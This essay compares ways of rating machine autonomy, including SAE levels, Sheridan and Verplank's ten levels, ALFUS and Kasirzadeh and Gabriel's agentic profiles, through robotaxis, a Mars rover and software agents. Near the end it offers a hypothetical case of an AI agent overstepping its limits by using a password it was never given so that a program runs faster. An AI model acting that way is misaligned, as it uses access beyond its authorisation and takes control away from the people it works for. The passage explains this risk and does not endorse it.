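A system at a higher level of automation can be easier to build than one at a lower level. An airport shuttle on an enclosed track is at Level 4 because it handles its own failures. A Level 3 feature that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, still needs a person ready to take over, but SAE International considers it much harder to build.

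The levels depend on both how a person and a system divide the work of driving and the conditions in which the system can do its share. SAE International treats these two factors as independent and says it merged them into one scale for simplicity. Moving from Level 3 to Level 4 changes who handles a failure, while moving to Level 5 only removes the limits on where and when the system can drive.

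"Nominal" is slightly too strong a term, because the levels do have an order. From Level 0 to Level 4, the system takes on more of the work at every step, and SAE International writes of "lower levels" and a "step-wise progression". The order reflects only how much of the driving, including the response to failures, the system handles. Since the driving task excludes choosing destinations, a car at a higher level has no more control over where it goes.

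SAE International says that no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level of automation. The level expresses what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, so a Level 5 feature would not drop to Level 4 just because it came across one road it could not handle.

### Ten ways to share a decision

An older scale describes how a person and a computer share a decision. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. Their report is best known for these ten levels:

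| Level | How the person and the computer share the job |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to the point of handing the job to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests an option, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
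| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person |

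A navigation app that lists several routes and recommends one is at Level 3 for route choice. A Tesla that selects the fastest route unless the driver picks another in time is close to Level 6. Waymo's app is closer to Level 5, because the rider sees the route before booking and can reject it, though only by declining the ride.

The same ride gets a different score for the choice of destination. A Waymo passenger who enters an address has made that decision herself and left the car to carry it out, which is Level 1. The scale can therefore show who chose the destination, as long as raters score that choice separately. Averaging Level 1 for the destination with Level 5 for the route gives Level 3, which would wrongly describe the car as one that suggests destinations and routes for the passenger to accept or ignore.

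Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards. A car could take the same roads at all three, so part of the scale measures how well the computer keeps people informed. At Level 10, the computer also decides whether to do the job, which for a car would be making the trip. Even then, the computer only accepts or declines an existing job, and the scale does not cover where that job came from.

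The aviation trade site eVTOL News rejects the idea of degrees, arguing that a person or system performs a given task either autonomously or under supervision. This is plausible for braking in a robotaxi, which no passenger or remote assistant supervises from moment to moment. It fits Level 6 badly, because the computer makes the choice but the person can still stop it.

eVTOL News also holds that autonomy exists only when a user delegates authority. On that view, Mike Hearn's imagined taxi, which nobody owns, might have no autonomy at all between rides, because no user has delegated anything to it. Most people would expect a machine with nobody in charge of it to score high.

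### ALFUS and the washing machine

In 2003, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a series of workshops with people who built and used unmanned vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. The result was a framework called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, or ALFUS. It scores a machine on three axes:

- mission complexity, which includes time limits, precision, rules of engagement and the need to work with others
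- environmental complexity, which includes terrain, light, weather, moving objects and radio interference
- human independence, which depends on how much of the sensing, analysis, planning and decision-making the machine does itself

*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) uses "autonomy level" only for human independence, which is one of its three axes. The other two supply the context, and all three together make up "contextual autonomous capability". To show why context is needed, the paper gives the example of a washing machine, which nobody would call highly autonomous just because it runs a whole cycle without anyone's help.

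Huang and colleagues allow for averaging the three scores into a single index, though they suspect that this would be too simple. One problem is that the weight given to each score can change which machine ranks as more autonomous. Suppose, using invented scores out of 10, that a washing machine gets 1 for its mission, 1 for its environment and 10 for human independence. A bomb-disposal robot that an operator steers through a damaged building gets 5, 6 and 1. Both average 4. If human independence counts for half the total and the other two scores for a quarter each, the washing machine scores higher, by 5.5 to 3.25. If the mission counts for half instead, the robot scores higher, by 4.25 to 3.25.

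No axis of ALFUS measures who chose the goal, because the framework treats goals as assigned. Huang and colleagues define autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, plan, decide and act "to achieve its goals as assigned". Even a machine in their highest category, which can operate without any operator intervention, completes missions it is given. A robotaxi could in principle reach that category and still go only where passengers sent it.

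One measure of a machine's autonomy is the percentage of a mission that its onboard processors plan and carry out. An operator could raise an empty robotaxi's score by moving the repositioning software from a central computer into the car, although the car would still go to the same zone.

### Four scales and a profile for Waymo

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose scales for AI agents ranging from programs that play board games to self-driving cars. They rate each agent from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and the four ratings make up its "agentic profile". They want to help regulators match rules to the agent.

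Efficacy is an agent's power to change things. It combines how much impact the agent can have with whether it acts in a simulation, through people who interpret or act on its output (a "mediated" environment), or directly in the physical world.

| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Only observes | Has no goal | Can do no task |
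| 1 | Does one task alone, with the rest under direct oversight | Small impact in a simulation | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take control | Moderate impact in a simulation, or small impact through people | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters closely related tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks, but needs the principal for critical decisions | Full impact in a simulation, moderate through people, or small in the physical world | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works in several different domains |
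| 4 | Does everything in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Full impact through people, or moderate in the physical world | Balances and sequences many subgoals | Works in most domains of human thought |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight or control | Full impact in the physical world | Also generates its own goals without limit and interprets vague ones | Does every cognitive task a human can |

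In one framework, Waymo's car scores 4 for autonomy because it handles traffic without human control but may ask for help in unusual situations. It scores 4 for efficacy because its actions affect other people on the road and are hard or impossible to undo. It also scores 4 for goal complexity because it must balance safety, speed and comfort while planning a route, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic rules. It scores only 2 for generality because all its tasks belong to driving and navigation.

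They rate three other systems in the same way: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and two language models, one from 2022 and one from 2024.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rightly do not add up the ratings. Waymo would total 14 and Claude 13, or 10 each without efficacy. A regulator could not tell from these totals that Waymo can run someone over while Claude can write a legal letter.

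### Oversight on one scale, goals on another

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from the SAE levels, replacing the driver with a principal. A driver watches the road and takes over the steering. A principal may do that too but is also the party the agent works for, so the adapted scale merges supervising the work with deciding what the work is.

A Level 5 driving system, the highest level of driving automation, still needs someone to give it a destination. An agent at the top of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale performs all tasks "without oversight or control". It is unclear whether such an agent could accept an address from a passenger, since naming a destination is a kind of control. They object to full autonomy because the principal loses control, which suggests that they mean more by it than a car without a driver.

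Below its top level, the autonomy scale measures how much a person has to watch and intervene. In the tables, an agent's ability to generate its own goals appears only at the top of the goal complexity scale, though the discussion of generality in the text also mentions agents with "self-set objectives".

One hypothetical car takes passengers wherever they ask, in all conditions, with no remote staff. Another chooses its own trips all day while an engineer sits inside, ready to take control. If naming an address does not count as control, the first car gets a 5 for autonomy and the second gets about a 2. Many engineers would accept that order, but people who think an autonomous car should choose its own destination would reverse it.

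A good reason for the scale is that a regulator deciding how closely to monitor a car needs to know what happens when nobody is watching. Who chose the destination may make little difference for that purpose. Keeping goals on a separate scale also lets the two ratings vary independently, as they do for these two cars. The autonomy rating is misleading only when someone uses it to judge whether a car chooses its own destination.

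Even the goal complexity scale is a poor measure of whether a vehicle chooses its own destinations. Its top level combines generating goals with interpreting vague ones, as the "agentic vehicles" levels also do, and it requires every ability from the levels below. A simple machine that picked random addresses and drove to them would therefore rate far below a Waymo car, even though the Waymo car doesn't choose its destinations.

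Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest several ways to measure goal complexity. One is to count the steps in a plan, or to compare that count with the number of steps people need for similar tasks. By that measure, a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles is a more complex goal than a ride across town, although the passenger chose both. Another is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the goal is. A machine that picks one of 4,096 addresses at random would have an entropy of 12 bits, the highest possible for that many addresses, even though it has no reason to go to any of them.

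### More goals, more autonomy?

Sifakis (2026) writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that "the richer the set of goals, the greater the agent's autonomy". In his view, a car that can only keep to its lane has little autonomy, and one that can also overtake and cross junctions has far more.

He divides goals into two kinds. A transient goal is finished once the agent reaches it, like parking, charging the battery to 80 per cent or arriving at a destination. An invariant goal is a condition the agent must always maintain, such as never colliding with anything. The car needs both kinds, because with only the goal of avoiding collisions it could stay parked and never reach its destination.

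Sifakis measures a car's autonomy by counting the goals it can pursue, regardless of who gave them to it. He defines an agent's mission as a set of goals that it "must achieve", and reaching a passenger's address could be one of them. A car that learned to park would become more autonomous even if it parked only when told to. Unlike Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale, this account makes no direct reference to oversight. If an engineer sat in a robotaxi with her foot over the brake, the car could still pursue the same goals, so it would be just as autonomous.

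It is also unclear how to compare two sets of goals. If one car can keep its lane and park, and another can keep its lane and overtake, neither set contains the other. Counting the goals does not help much, because parallel, angled and garage parking could count as one goal or three.

Sifakis's formula counts invariant goals, which are conditions a car must maintain. If an operator tells a car never to leave Nashville, the restriction adds a goal to the set, so on a literal reading it makes the car more autonomous. Sifakis clearly means the set to grow with the car's abilities. The formula would work better if it counted only the transient goals that a car can achieve within its constraints, but it would still leave out who selects those goals.

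### Five vehicles compared

A description that names the parties involved avoids most of these problems. The table below describes five vehicles this way. A people mover is a driverless train or shuttle that carries passengers between terminals.

| Vehicle | Who sets the end | Who picks the route | Who can redirect it | How closely people oversee it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport people mover | The airport, which fixes the stops | Whoever laid the track | The airport's staff, but only along the track | Staff usually watch from a control room |
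| Occupied robotaxi | The passenger | The car's route planner, on roads the operator allows | The passenger and the operator | Remote staff can monitor it and help when it gets stuck |
| The same robotaxi, empty | The operator sets the objective, and software selects the zone | The car's route planner, on roads the operator allows | The operator | The same as with a passenger |
| Perseverance, the Mars rover | NASA's scientists | The planning team, with the rover finding its way between waypoints | The team, when it sends new instructions | The team approves each plan, but nobody can step in immediately during a drive |
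| Hearn's self-owning taxi | The passenger during a ride, otherwise whoever first programmed it | The taxi's route planner | The passenger during a ride, otherwise perhaps nobody | Nobody, apart from the police and other authorities |

J3016 puts the people mover and both robotaxis at Level 4, although the people mover has no route to choose and the empty robotaxi's software selects where to go. Hearn's taxi could also be at Level 4. Perseverance has no level because the standard covers only motor vehicles on roads.

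A robotaxi's passenger chooses its destination, but once the passenger gets out, a program chooses where it goes next, for the operator's purposes. The car's sensors, driving software and oversight stay the same. Its SAE level does not change, and its four ratings under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework probably would not either.

The number of people who can redirect a vehicle is also a poor measure of its autonomy. Two parties can redirect an occupied robotaxi, while passengers on a people mover cannot choose where it stops. The people mover is not more autonomous as a result, because it does not choose its stops either.

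Some vehicles, such as Perseverance and the empty robotaxi, have no definite order of autonomy because different measures rank them differently. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale, Perseverance would probably get 3, since its team makes the critical decisions, and the robotaxi 4. The robotaxi's software also selects a zone, whereas scientists choose the rover's destination. But if oversight means the ability to step in right now, the rover has less of it because of the signal delay, which makes it more autonomous by that measure.

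Each vehicle is more autonomous than the other in one respect, so neither ranks higher overall. Giving each a single score requires deciding how much selecting a zone counts relative to being out of immediate reach, and no fact about either vehicle determines the answer.

Hearn's taxi scores at least as high as the empty robotaxi in every column. It is still not self-directing, because it cannot change its own goals.

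### Scope for software agents

The same division between ends and means appears in software agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers and code editors. The user sets a goal, such as making a slow program run faster, and the agent decides which files to open, what to change and how to test the result.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, allows models to pursue only goals that follow from their instructions. They may not adopt other goals, such as self-preservation, as ends in themselves. Before a model works on its own for a long time, it needs a scope that its user has confirmed or that is clear from the context. The scope covers which subgoals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the model has to stop and ask.

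Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models, likewise uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude follows. Its standards for a conscientious professional include staying within the scope of what principals have asked and authorised. If Claude cannot see a way to do a task as specified, Anthropic would prefer that it say so rather than bypass a safeguard to finish the job.

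Both documents describe what the companies want and are not evidence of what their models do. A model that left its scope would not necessarily have a goal of its own, because an agent can exceed its authority in order to do exactly what its user asked. For example, it might speed up a program by using a password that nobody gave it permission to use. Max Tegmark's car has the same fault when it reaches the airport with its passenger covered in vomit.

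The problem is harder to prevent in software than on the road. A robotaxi's route planner can only combine roads on its map, so an operator can rule out a freeway by deleting it. A software agent can write new commands as it works, and nobody can list them all in advance. Even if the user fully settles the goal in one sentence, someone still has to make clear which ways of reaching it are off limits.
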